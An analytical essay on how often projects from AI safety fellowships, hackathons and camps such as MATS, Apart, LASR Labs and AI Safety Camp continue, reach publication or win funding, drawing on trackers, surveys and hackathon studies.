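Reports come from teams, while the Studio and Fellowship figures count people, so 45/485 (9%) does not give the share of projects that reach the Studio, and 22/105 (21%) does not give the share of fellows who publish. If Studio teams had three members each, the 45 people would represent only 15 projects, and 9% would be too high. The 21% for publications could be too low. If fellows worked in teams of four and each of the 22 papers came from a different team, 88 fellows would have contributed to a paper, or 84% of the total. If a few productive teams wrote most of the papers, the share would be much lower.

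The figures also cover different periods. Apart has run the Fellowship since 2023 but added the Studio only in December 2024, so most of the 105 fellows can't have passed through it. This explains why there are more fellows than Studio participants, even though the Studio now comes before the Fellowship. Apart also says that many recent Studio proposals became NeurIPS workshop papers directly, without a Fellowship.

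The numbers of fellows and publications are the same in the last two rows of the table, although one row is from before June and Apart labeled the other as updated in November 2025. In the same document, Apart listed a paper accepted to the main NeurIPS conference since June, four workshop papers from its teams, and a follow-up to a hackathon project that was "now in Fellowship". It probably updated only some of the totals. The hackathon total rose by three, but Apart wrote that it had run five since June.

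Apart could get a real conversion rate by tracking every report from one hackathon, as medical researchers do with conference abstracts. It would have to track the projects, not just the people. One participant in a March 2024 hackathon later contributed to a research project in Apart's lab and presented it at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Apart describes this as a success, and it was one for the participant, but it doesn't show that the weekend project went any further.

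Staged support also lasts only as long as the organization can pay for it. In its 2025 appeal, Apart asked for $954,800 to run for a year and said it needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months. Without new money, teams in the middle of a Fellowship would have lost their project managers and computing. Apart survived, but in November it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its proposed budget. It was turning away qualified applicants for lack of funds, so some projects now stop after the weekend because the Studio cannot take them.

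### How many hackathon projects continue

Studies of hackathon projects outside AI safety give a rough idea of what happens when nobody provides a next stage. The clearest figures come from McIntosh and Hardin, whose study appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021). They examined all 11,889 projects from one league's US student hackathons in 2018 and 2019 that had a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, using scripts to check when teams made changes. About 85% of all changes came within the first month, and only 7% of the projects showed any activity after six months. That share would probably be even lower if the study had included projects without a GitHub repository.

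The 7% figure covers mostly student projects to build an app or a gadget, and it measures changes to code, not progress on a research question. A team could be writing a paper without changing its code, or could count as active because it fixed a typo a year later. The figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for Apart's 485 reports, and it is even less informative about MATS projects, which people have worked on full-time for months. It does suggest that weekend projects usually stop quickly without further support, and that many of the projects Apart's funnel drops would have stopped anyway.

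However, parts of a project can outlast it. *One-off Events?* (2022) tracked code from 22,183 hackathon projects through a very large archive of public software. About a third of the code written at the events reappeared in other projects. Checking only whether the original repositories were still active would have missed this. Other researchers can likewise reuse a fellowship project's test questions or analysis code in their experiments, though nobody has traced this for AI safety programs.

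Participants' intentions are a poor guide to whether they will continue a project. A study in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) followed five teams. About 70% of their members said they meant to continue, but none stayed involved. Other groups came across two of the projects and continued them. One group had already been planning similar software, and the other saw the project as a useful addition to its existing product. Five teams is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be careful with statements such as AI Safety Camp's that most of its teams are continuing.

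In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb examined a large set of hackathon projects and treated short-term and long-term continuation separately, because a burst of work in the weeks after an event may not lead to anything lasting. *Hack your organizational innovation*, a review of such studies, found that projects were more likely to continue if they helped participants' careers, if an organization gave them support and mentors, or if they built on an existing product. Most of these conditions fit the MATS extension fairly well, since a fellow gets a workplace and a mentor, and a publication helps with the next job. These findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because organizations tend to support projects that already look likely to succeed.

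Organizers can't do much for participants who don't want to continue. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) warns that most participants may have no interest in further work, or may lose it quickly, and advises organizers to find and help those who want to continue. Apart's Studio is one way to do this. At MATS, by contrast, nearly everyone in recent cohorts apparently applied to stay.

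*Science hackathons for developing interdisciplinary research and collaborations* describes the closest match to Apart's events, a hackathon for scientists with five projects. The organizers paid for follow-up meetings, and they recommend checking in with team leaders every month. When they wrote their account, none of the teams had published a paper yet, but one had a paper under review at a journal and another had sent a journal an inquiry about its own. A third team had a book chapter under review, a fourth had released code and was maintaining it, and the fifth had nearly finished a draft.

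## From results to a publication

To turn a poster with a promising graph into a published paper, the team has to run the missing experiments, write the paper, agree on the text, submit it, answer the reviewers and, quite often, resubmit it elsewhere. Fellows can speed up the first few steps by working harder, but the rest depend on conference schedules and mostly happen after the program has ended.

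### From a poster to a decision

Of the steps to publication, running the missing experiments varies most in length. Strange behavior in one language model is enough for a poster, but reviewers will want to know whether other models do the same and whether there is a more ordinary explanation. MATS fellows had four months for these experiments and the writing in the spring 2024 extension, while a LASR Labs team has 12 weeks for everything from the first experiment to submission.

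Writing a paper takes weeks, even full-time. *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's account of running the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, quotes a fellow who did most of the writing for a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks. Conference papers are much shorter, but six full-time weeks is about 240 hours, which would take 48 weeks for a fellow who has started a job and can spare five hours a week.

Everyone named on the paper then has to approve the text, and the team has to agree on the order of the names. This can take an afternoon, or weeks if one fellow has moved on and the mentor is busy with the next cohort. A draft can miss a deadline while it waits for comments.

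A team can post a preprint at any time, but a conference usually takes submissions once a year. A team that misses the deadline has to find a workshop or wait for another conference. MATS concluded that many fellows would benefit from planning their projects around these deadlines, with milestones along the way. Deadlines help teams finish papers, but they also push teams towards experiments that fit the time left, whether or not those experiments would settle the question.

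Reviewers at large machine learning conferences took 9 to 10 weeks to review a submission, authors had a week to reply, and a decision followed two to three weeks later, according to *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021). The whole process took 12 to 14 weeks, about as long as a fellowship's main phase. On this timetable, a paper submitted to NeurIPS on May 22, 2024 would get its decision in mid-August at the earliest. The MATS extension ended on July 25, so any fellow who had to revise and resubmit did so without the program's support.

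The median author at NeurIPS 2021 estimated about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). So when a fellow reports that a paper is "under review at NeurIPS", a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of acceptance is about one in four, adjusted for what readers know about the paper.

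If every submission had a 25.8% chance of acceptance, 45% of papers would be accepted within two attempts and 59% within three. Three rounds of review take 36 to 42 weeks, not counting the gaps between one conference's decision and the next one's deadline. The real chances aren't the same each time, because a weak paper is still weak at the second conference. Many authors also give up instead of resubmitting.

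*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a search for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. It found 427 (34%) in other venues, 177 only on arXiv (a preprint site), and 76 as loose PDFs, but no trace of the other 584 (46%). The search relied on similar titles and the contact author's name, so it would have missed papers that changed a lot, but a large share of work that was good enough to submit probably never came out.

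Some of the rejected papers were very good, and the most cited of them has more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year. More recently, NeurIPS 2024 rejected a paper that went on to win a best paper award at ICLR 2025, and its senior author said the main contributions hadn't changed significantly in between, according to *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). That team resubmitted, but former fellows with new jobs and no funding have less reason to, so a good project can stop after a rejection.

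### What the MATS tracker shows

The best figures on how many fellows reach publication come from MATS's tracker of alumni papers and citations. They appear in a May 2026 analysis meant to help MATS choose fellows for its autumn cohort.

The analysis is unsigned, but it uses internal application scores and mentors' evaluations, so the author was probably a MATS employee or someone working for MATS. An AI coding agent may have done much of the work, since MATS's overview describes one of the data problems as "Saved to project memory". The analysis also shows signs of haste. Two tables on the same page disagree about whether 12 or 13 fellows from the ninth cohort had published, and according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the first version of the model for predicting publications mistakenly left out most of the data from three cohorts. These are reasons to be careful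 with the statistical models, but the counts below are simpler, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives matching percentages.

| Latest cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Share | Median publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 |
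| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 |

In the fifth to eighth cohorts, 134 of 179 extension fellows (75%) had published something by May 2026, compared with 69 of 116 fellows (59%) who left after the main phase. The tracker lists each person under the latest phase they took part in, so the ".0" rows for these cohorts contain only people who left after the main phase. I read labels ending in ".1" as the extension because "5.1" meant the extension in spring 2024, and the 8.1 row has 75 fellows, the same number as the extension after summer 2025.

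The tracker counts papers, so these figures should be stricter than the 2024 alumni survey's 68%, which included forum posts, but they are a looser measure than a conference acceptance rate. MATS reported at the time that mentors of the fifth cohort judged 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated capable of writing a first-author paper for a top conference. Two years later, 33 of the 51 people listed for that cohort (65%) had a publication of any kind. The mentors were assessing ability, and people who are able to publish often do other work instead.

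The 14% for the ninth cohort mostly reflects censoring, because the analysis came only six weeks after the cohort finished with a symposium on March 28, 2026. MATS warns that these fellows had had only about six months to publish, but only about four months had passed since the first day of the program. A paper submitted to a conference on the last day would still have been under review. The 12 fellows with publications presumably had preprints, workshop papers or work they had started earlier. The row also includes all 87 fellows, because none had yet moved to a 9.1. Once the ninth cohort has had as much time, it should therefore be compared with the whole eighth cohort, where 57 of 96 fellows (59%) had published.

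### Does the extension explain the gap?

The gap between 59% and 75% (about 15 percentage points, give or take 11) is unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling the cohorts understates the gap, because the eighth cohort, which has had the least time to publish, supplies 42% of the extension fellows but only 18% of the others. If both groups had the same mix of cohorts, the rates would be 58% and 77%, a gap of 19 points.

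But MATS picked these fellows for their promise, as it did for the spring 2024 extension, and many would probably have published anyway. After summer 2025, 23 fellows didn't continue. If MATS accepted its usual 80% of applicants, it turned down about 19 of those 23, so the 8.0 row would consist mostly of people whose mentor or reviewers had doubts.

Whether selection could explain the whole gap depends partly on how well MATS can spot future authors. In its analysis, MATS built models to predict who would publish, using only information from applications. When comparing a fellow who had published with one who hadn't, the models gave the published fellow a higher score 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS calls these results optimistic because it tested the models on the same fellows it had used to build them.

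Suppose that mentors and reviewers, who have also seen several weeks of research, manage only 65%. Suppose too that their scores roughly follow a bell curve and that the top 61% of fellows, the share in the tracker, get an extension. Then 76% of the chosen fellows and 57% of the rest would publish even if the extension had no effect. The tracker's adjusted figures are 77% and 58%, so modest skill at picking fellows would be enough to explain the gap.

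That calculation can't rule out a real effect, since four to twelve months of paid research must help some people finish papers. But a mentor deciding whether the extension is worth the money shouldn't assume it adds 15 or 19 points.

Comparing whole cohorts would avoid the selection problem, since each cohort includes both the fellows chosen for extensions and those who weren't. In the tracker, 44% of the sixth cohort are extension fellows and 76% of the cohort have published. In the seventh cohort, 63% are extension fellows and 77% have published, although that cohort had about half a year less to publish. These figures are consistent with extensions having a moderate effect on publication, and almost as consistent with their having no effect.

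MATS accepted 36 fellows for the spring 2024 extension, but the tracker's 5.1 row has only 25. Some of the missing 11 probably returned for a later cohort and are counted there instead, and others may not be in the tracker at all. The publication rate for that extension could be anywhere from 53%, if none of the 11 published, to 83%, if all of them did. Returning fellows would also raise the rates for later rows, because they have had more time and more MATS funding than the other fellows in those rows. This may be part of why 6.1 reached 94%.

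As in the alumni surveys, the papers don't necessarily come from the fellowship project. The median fellow in 6.1 has three publications, so many of those papers must be about something else. Extension fellows may just be more likely to stay in research, and therefore to write papers.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey shows hardly any gap in publication rates between fellows who left after the main phase and those who stayed for the extension. The percentages MATS reports for the fifth to eighth cohorts imply that 26 of 42 respondents who left had published (62%), against 35 of 54 extension fellows (65%). For papers at top conferences, the figures were 31% and 35%. A third of those extension fellows came from the eighth cohort, whose extension had barely begun. Without that cohort, the publication rates are 74% and 81%, from only 63 people. Fellows who left and published nothing also had little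 reason to answer, which would make the gap look smaller, so the tracker is the better source for this comparison.

A fairer test would compare fellows who just got an extension with those who just missed one. Thomas-Walters proposed the same kind of comparison for admission to the programs. The test would need several cohorts because MATS turns down so few fellows for extensions.

### Programs built around a paper

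LASR Labs gives figures that are much closer to a completion rate, because each team has one project and has to submit one paper.

| Cohort | Accepted | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 of 5 teams | NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference |
| 2024 | 5 of 5 papers | NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | Half of the papers | NeurIPS |

The first two rows come from LASR Labs's call for its summer 2025 program, and the third from its call for summer 2026. The 100% rate for 2024 and the 50% rate for 2025 probably aren't comparable, because the 2024 papers were all at workshops, which are easier to get into, while the 2025 figure seems to refer to the main conference. LASR Labs has since listed three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of them chosen for a talk. If all three came from the spring cohort, that cohort had six papers, and its 50% acceptance rate would be well above the 25.8%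 rate at NeurIPS in 2021. The 2023 row mixes both kinds of venue, and LASR doesn't say how many papers went to each.

Program timing may explain some of the change. The 2024 papers came from a summer program. LASR's next winter program ends on April 9, 2027, about six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline, if it falls when it did in 2024. A team could use those weeks to turn a finished draft into a conference submission. A team that finishes in October has missed the NeurIPS deadline by five months and may prefer a workshop or a preprint.

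These are small numbers from recruitment notices, and LASR Labs hasn't given a rate for every cohort. Its latest notice lists successes but not the total number of papers. Still, 9 of the 10 teams in the first two rows had something accepted, which is a strikingly high share. A LASR team has far more hours per paper than a lone fellow, and the program picks people who want to write a paper. A program for exploring new ideas would probably not do as well by this measure.

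PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and law into AI safety. In 2023, it tried a lighter way of getting its 18 fellows to write by introducing three project reports, due at the start, middle and end of the summer. Fellows described their goal and plan, explained how the work might make AI safer, and imagined how the project could fail. The later reports also covered progress.

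Nora and Dusan believed that the reports helped fellows plan and increased the amount and quality of the research they had written up by the end. That's plausible, since a fellow who has written three reports has much of the material for a paper. But several other things had changed since 2022. Fellows now spent six weeks working together in Prague, presented at a public symposium, and had about three more years of research experience on average. The organizers' view is an informed impression, since they give no count of outputs for the two years.

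Some projects got further toward publication than others. In their project list, the organizers mark a paper on using liability law to reduce AI risk as published and note that the fellow on another project submitted no written work.

For the 2024 program, PIBBSS again reported more publication-ready work than the year before, and it thought the fellows' greater seniority had helped. Nearly all of the 12 projects it lists have a recorded talk, but only four link to a paper, a forum post or a published work in progress. Others were still on the way to publication. The retrospective's highlights list one fellow's study of cooperation between language models as accepted by a conference, while the appendix lists it as still being prepared for submission, perhaps because its status changed while the retrospective was being written. Reports can help fellows produce a draft by September, but someone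 still has to finish it after the program ends. PIBBSS named more structured support after the fellowship as something to improve.

### Theory and governance

Theoretical work often takes longer. MATS tells applicants to its theory track to produce something concrete by the end of the program, such as a technical report or a formal result, but expects many of them to keep refining it afterwards. Finishing a proof with one missing step can take a week or a year, and more computing time won't necessarily help. We would therefore learn little about either program by comparing the publication rates of a cohort of theorists and a cohort of experimenters after six months.

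A paper may never have been the goal of a governance fellowship project. GovAI, ERA, Pivotal Research and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) all train people for work in which the finished product can be a memo to a regulator or a briefing for a legislator's staff. Comparable completion figures for these programs are hard to find and would be hard to interpret, because a fellow might deliver a memo on time to the one official who needed it and leave no public record.

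Governance projects at MATS can lead to different kinds of output. According to MATS, eight of the 54 posters from winter 2026 were on governance and strategy. One team's survey of Americans' worries about AI could become an ordinary journal article. Another team mapped gaps in Congress's authority to deal with biological attacks that use AI. A short memo on those gaps might do more good than a paper, particularly if it reached a committee while a bill could still be changed. A third team checked AI companies against the EU's Code of Practice. Those findings would lose much of their value if they spent a year in review while the companies changed their policies.

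A governance program that wants to report completion should first ask each fellow who the work is for and when that person needs it. It could then record whether the recipient got the work and, later, whether they used it. It could record publication separately. Confidential memos would be harder to report, but the program could count them without releasing the text.

### How often presented work gets published elsewhere

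Researchers have measured how often presentations become papers far more in medicine than in AI safety. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (2018), a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, combined 425 studies that had followed a total of 307,028 conference abstracts for at least two years after the meeting. About 37% of the abstracts led to a full publication.

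*How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?*, by the same reviewers, reports that 60% of abstracts on randomized trials, the most expensive and carefully planned kind of medical study, were later published in full. Using only studies that recorded the time to publication, it estimates that 46% of all abstracts and 69% of those on randomized trials would be published in full within ten years. The share rises with time, but about half of what researchers present at conferences never becomes a full paper.

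The publication rate also depends on what counts as a publication. The 77% rate for qualitative health research, mentioned earlier, is about twice Cochrane's figure. But *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research* shows that only 642 of those 867 publications were journal articles. Counting only journal articles lowers the rate to 57%.

Fellowship projects could be published more or less often than medical abstracts. Many abstracts describe a study whose data are already in, while a fellow's poster may show half an experiment, so more posters should never become papers. But anyone in machine learning can post a preprint within days, and a tracker may count it. Cochrane's 37% is most useful as a warning against treating full publication as normal. If a program followed every poster for two years and found papers for 40%, that would be an ordinary result for research in general. It would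 look poor only beside the much higher figures that programs get by counting people who have published anything.

### When the paper is no longer about safety

Projects change as the results come in, and the finished paper may have little to do with AI safety. Fellows then have to decide whether to publish it anyway. Two of the six papers from one round of the AI company Anthropic's fellows program led to a public argument about this.

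*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks on which AI models do worse when they reason for longer. It includes a test related to self-preservation, but most of it concerns ordinary performance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents a way to train models without human-labeled answers, which could help companies build more capable systems.

Critics argued that a program that recruits people to work on safety should give them safety projects. Otherwise a junior fellow may have to choose between refusing a mentor's project and helping with something they think is harmful. Critics were also not persuaded by the defense that the training method would help people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, because by that reasoning almost any method by which AI helps to train better AI would count as safety research. Some also pointed to the company's financial interests,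 which could unintentionally influence what its researchers find worthwhile.

Defenders replied that research rarely ends where researchers expect. If fellows could publish only what stayed on topic, some would have nothing to show for months of work, and any safety findings in the abandoned papers would be lost. They also thought the papers could do little harm, because companies already spend far more on making AI capable than on making it safe. Some knew the researchers and trusted their motives. If the papers were a mistake, they said, honest disagreement about what helps safety was a simpler explanation than corporate pressure.

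The defense works better for the first paper than for the second. People who rely on models' reasoning benefit from knowing that models get worse when they reason for longer, and suppressing that finding would protect nobody. Publishing a better training method, however, mainly spreads the method, and a contribution to companies' work isn't a safety result just because they already spend a lot. Fellows could still publish the parts that bear on safety and leave the method out, although a mentor who wants it published may have the final say. Programs can at least warn applicants that a project may move in this direction. A publication tracker that doesn't record topics will count either paper as a success.

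## Continuing without a funded extension

AI Safety Camp has no extension phase. After the final talks, teams that continue fit the work around their jobs and degrees. They get no pay from the camp and set their own deadlines. SPAR teams are in much the same position. Some projects have reached major conferences this way, one almost four years after it began.

AI Safety Camp keeps a public spreadsheet of its teams' papers, forum posts and code, and asks people to add whatever is missing. The spreadsheet goes back to the first camp, in 2018, so readers can follow individual projects for much longer than a typical alumni survey allows.

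### Four projects

In early 2018, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse began an AI Safety Camp project on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, in "Newcomblike" environments. In these environments, the outcome depends partly on a prediction of what the agent will do. (In the original thought experiment, a predictor puts a million dollars in one of two boxes only if it expects the player to take that box alone.) The paper came out in December 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it in 2021 for a spotlight presentation. Anyone checking two years after the camp would have counted the project as unpublished. The team had unusually close ties to the program, since AI Safety Camp credits Linsefors with initiating it.

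The 2021 team whose game-playing agents ignored the coin published much faster. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau and James Le, working with Lee Sharkey, had a workshop paper soon after the camp. The full version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared at the main ICML conference in 2022. A team that leaves a camp with a written paper mostly has to revise and resubmit it, which a few people can do in their evenings. The spreadsheet has three rows for this project because the team also wrote two forum posts and the YouTuber Robert Miles made a video about the results, so counting rows would overstate the number of successful projects.

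At the fourth camp, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang asked what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Three of the four continued researching together afterward and wrote a second series of posts. According to a note in the spreadsheet, Shimi was already working on this question before applying and would probably have written roughly as much without the camp. The team's continued work is therefore less surprising, and it is weaker evidence of the camp's influence.

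Some projects are still listed as drafts. At the ninth camp, in 2024, Marcel Mir, Alex Champandard and the camp organizer Remmelt Ellen proposed a minimal way for AI developers to document the individual items in their training data. Their entry links to a draft, with a note that they will publish it later. This doesn't prove that they stopped working on it, because some entries are out of date. Two other papers from the same camp are still listed as "under review" for ICLR 2024, a conference that took place more than two years ago.

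### Leads, and the people who stay

An unfunded project needs someone who wants to work on it without pay. At AI Safety Camp, this is usually the project lead, who proposed the question and chose the team. The camp assesses prospective leads on whether they have the commitment and time to follow through, because it doesn't want them to let their teams down.

A team without an active lead can still do a lot during the camp but may find it harder to finish its work. In 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis led a team of 11 that wanted to use language models to extend human thinking. Dupuis fell ill at the start and often had other commitments. AI Safety Camp (2023) reported that the others still worked on six main projects. However, the spreadsheet lists only two posts from the team. The illness may not be the main reason there were so few, because six projects would have been a lot for any lead to follow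 up.

Teams rarely stay together as a whole. At the tenth camp, in 2025, Abram Demski gave weekly talks on a research agenda about trust and met individually with each of four participants. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became coauthors of Demski's paper. Afterwards, Hsia and Roman Malov, who was not an author, continued to meet regularly with Demski. Rapoport did not, so an author list is a poor guide to who carried on.

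Sometimes one member finishes a part of the project alone. While the 2023 team was still working on its report about the neuroscience of human values, one member, Mateusz Bagiński, was writing a post about the difference between wanting something and liking it. The spreadsheet includes the post but not the team's report. A single author doesn't have to wait for other people's chapters or get a team to agree on the text.

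Personal contact seems to last longer than the projects. The median respondent to Arb Research's survey had interacted with five other participants since the camp. Two respondents had begun new AI safety collaborations with people they met there, on topics unrelated to their camp project. Few people answered the survey, and those who did were probably more attached to the camp than most participants. Continued contact can easily make it seem that a team is still working on its project when the members have moved on to something else.

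### What the spreadsheet leaves out

About 39 of the 74 teams from the first eight camps (53%) have at least one entry in the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet also has entries for the ninth camp, which started with 26 projects.

| In the spreadsheet | Projects |
|---|---|
| A paper, post or code | 10 |
| A draft only | 1 |
| A note that something is coming | 5 |
| No entry | 10 |

Of the five teams with only a note, one wrote that it was "drafting" and another invited readers to subscribe to a member's forum posts. So between 10 and 16 of the 26 teams had an output, depending on what we count as one.

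Four of the 14 teams from the 2023 camp have no entry in the spreadsheet of papers, posts and software, but that doesn't mean they failed. One of them, Koen Holtman's standards team, later raised more money than any other team in the camp's history. Its draft text for the EU doesn't fit well in those categories. Other missing teams may well have stopped in their first month, but readers can't tell from the spreadsheet which ones did.

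The 53% doesn't measure follow-through either, because many teams published their entries during the camp. Shimi's team wrote a series of posts, but only the last five came out after the camp, and even those may not have been complete. Measuring follow-through would require a date for every entry and a row for every team with nothing to report.

### Grants and computing

A grant for a project is better evidence of follow-through than a list of publications, because a funder has agreed to pay for more of the same work. Arb Research reported that AI Safety Camp projects had raised roughly $600,000 after the camp, with a median first grant of $20,000. The camp's own list at the time totaled $613,000 for nine projects.

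By early 2025 the total had more than doubled. In its fundraising appeal for the eleventh camp, AI Safety Camp listed $1.4 million in grants to 11 projects.

| Project | Camp | First grant listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI | 8th | $10,000 | $594,000 |
| Why advanced AI can't be made safe | 7th | $170,000 | $305,000 |
| Modelling cooperation | 3rd | $24,000 | $240,000 |
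| Modularity in neural networks | 6th | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Multi-objective alignment | 5th | $20,000 | $46,000 |
| Bounded rationality | 1st | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Language models as research tools | 6th | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Disclosure of training data | 9th | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Virtual AI Safety Unconference | 9th | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Survey on AI risk scenarios | 4th | $5,000 | $5,000 |
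| Agents that ask for help | 5th | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The top three projects received 83% of the money. Holtman's standards team accounts for about three-quarters of the increase since the earlier list. The median first grant fell from $20,000 to $10,000, but only because two more projects with $10,000 grants joined the list. At the rate MATS will pay extension fellows this winter, $10,000 would support one person for less than six weeks. For a typical funded team, the first grant pays for some computing or a short period of full-time work, and the members still have to earn a living elsewhere.

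A small grant can lead to a large one. The standards team started with $10,000, and the cooperation team with $24,000. Ariel Gil of the standards team argued that volunteers can start such work at the camp and that it is easier to fund once it has some initial results. This seems right for these two projects, but seven of the 11 projects have only one grant on the list.

The first nine camps had 100 teams, 11% of which are known to have raised money. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the list of grants is incomplete. It lacked the modularity team's $125,000, a fifth of the earlier total, until a former participant wrote in, and it still lacks later grants for related work that the same person mentioned. On the other hand, the list includes an unconference, which is an event rather than a research project, and the uncontrollability project that received $305,000 is led by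 Ellen, an organizer. Organizers stay with the program from year to year, which gives them an advantage over ordinary participants in keeping a project alive.

The LTFF supported six of these 11 projects but provided only 13% of the total funding. About half came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made larger grants to fewer projects. The LTFF's closure therefore affects how many camp projects get funding more than how much they receive in total. The usual minimum grant at its successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, is as large as the camp's median first grant, so teams like those that got by on $3,000 or $5,000 might now have to ask for more than they need or apply elsewhere.

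Computing is a smaller expense, and some teams get it without a cash grant. AI Safety Camp has budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing at its twelfth camp, but only as part of running the program. A team at the tenth camp, which was testing whether simple classifiers can detect deception from a language model's internal activity, found its own computing. It submitted a workshop paper in mid-February, about halfway through the camp. Over the next two months, it ran more experiments, began work on a new test setting, and won free computing from a pilot program for interpretability research. The team had work to show when it applied, unlike teams that finish their first experiments in April.

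### The tenth camp

The tenth camp, which ran from January to April 2025, had invited applications to join 32 projects. AI Safety Camp (2025) published summaries and links for 27 of them, apparently in late summer, since it was then about to open applications for the next camp. The other five may have failed to recruit a team, merged with another project or stopped early.

The table sorts the 27 by what each team reported about its own status. A few could reasonably go in a different row.

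| Stated status | Projects |
|---|---|
| A paper, finished or submitted | 5 |
| No paper, but more work planned or under way | 6 |
| Inconclusive or very early results, with no plan to continue | 2 |
| No plan given | 14 |

Two of the five teams with a paper, Demski's and the one working on deception, were also continuing. That makes eight of 27 teams (30%) with further work planned or under way, well below the "most" AI Safety Camp had reported for 2021 and 2023. Teams that don't mention a plan may still have one, but these summaries came out several months after the last talk, when some of the early enthusiasm had presumably worn off, so they are probably closer to what teams actually do.

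The papers vary in how closely they match the original plan, so searching only for a project's original title can miss the paper it led to. One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks in several layers, while one of Google's Gemma models doesn't rely on them at all. The team submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. Another team tested whether larger models update their beliefs more in line with Bayes' theorem, and published its paper and code. A project called "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World" led to a survey of representation engineering, a way of finding and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model.

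Plans to continue range from modest to very ambitious. A team of 23 people studying how transformers solve differential equations released an intermediate report and planned to check its preliminary results. A team working on AI systems with virtuous character planned to finish a dataset, publish it, train a model on it and write at least three papers, which would be a heavy workload even for paid fellows. Demski's group was already meeting regularly after the camp, which is better evidence of follow-through than a list of plans.

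The two inconclusive projects had different problems. A team comparing brain recordings with activity inside GPT-2 found small correlations that needed more experiments, and its only listed output is a short talk. An interpretability team got stuck while training one of its analysis tools, but it left more for others to use. It described an experiment that somebody else could run next, and completed a separate study of how models plan ahead, with code and a forum post.

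Good results don't guarantee a write-up. Benjamin Kolb's team tested ways to limit how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect goal. Its versions of quantilization, which keeps a system's behavior close to a trusted pattern, outperformed the usual method in both settings it tried. The only output AI Safety Camp lists for the project is another short talk. A third team, which was trying to automate safety research, had not yet published its planned forum post. But its template for steering language models is now part of the official code of the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana, and can remain useful there even if the team never meets again.

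AI Safety Camp doesn't seem to have published a similar set of outputs for the eleventh camp, which ended in April 2026.

### Coming back with a new team

A lead who still wants to pursue the question can use the next camp as a kind of extension. Kolb was on a soft-optimization team at the 2023 camp, joined a 2024 team designing agents that aim for a good enough result rather than the best possible one, and led a project in 2025. Simon Fischer was on the first two of these teams, but most of the other members changed each time. Nell Watson led teams at three camps in a row, all on fitting AI systems to the values of individual users.

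Autostructures, a tenth-camp project on using AI to build research tools and interfaces, is a more direct case. Its team described the work as ongoing in 2025. Groundless, the group behind the project, offered it again as one of three projects for the camp that began in January 2026.

Coming back gives leads new help at no cost, but it is slow. A lead who finishes in April waits until January for the next team, then has to explain the project to people who weren't there for the early mistakes. AI Safety Camp seems to value continuity, since it told donors that money for longer-term planning would especially help research agendas it hosts repeatedly.

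Some leads recruit from several programs at once. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's project on automating alignment research had eight members from the ninth camp, four from SPAR and three from MARS, another mentoring program. Together they produced at least three literature reviews. Each program could reasonably list these reviews among its outputs.

In all these cases the lead's agenda continues, but the original experiment may not. One could say Kolb's 2023 project survived, because soft optimization was still under study two years later, or that it ended, because a different team was testing different methods. Anyone tracking project survival would have to decide in advance whether to count continued agendas or continued experiments.

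### EleutherAI's summer program

EleutherAI, a research organization that grew out of an online community, ran its first Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025 with no budget. The idea came from a conversation on its chat server about newcomers who wanted to contribute but didn't know how. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications, got more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects.

Two projects stopped after the first week. The other ten continued to the end, when 99 participants (70%) were still active. EleutherAI was pleasantly surprised by that share and expected it to be lower in 2026. These figures cover only the program itself, but they provide a baseline that AI Safety Camp's records lack, because they include how many projects and people started and how many dropped out.

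Some participants continued for months without pay. EleutherAI lists four papers accepted at workshops or similar sessions, with a few more under submission. Other teams released a Python package or a website. If each accepted paper came from a different project, a third of the 12 projects had led to one by the 2026 retrospective. The four papers have 27 authors, some of whom may be mentors, so at most 19% of the 142 participants co-wrote one.

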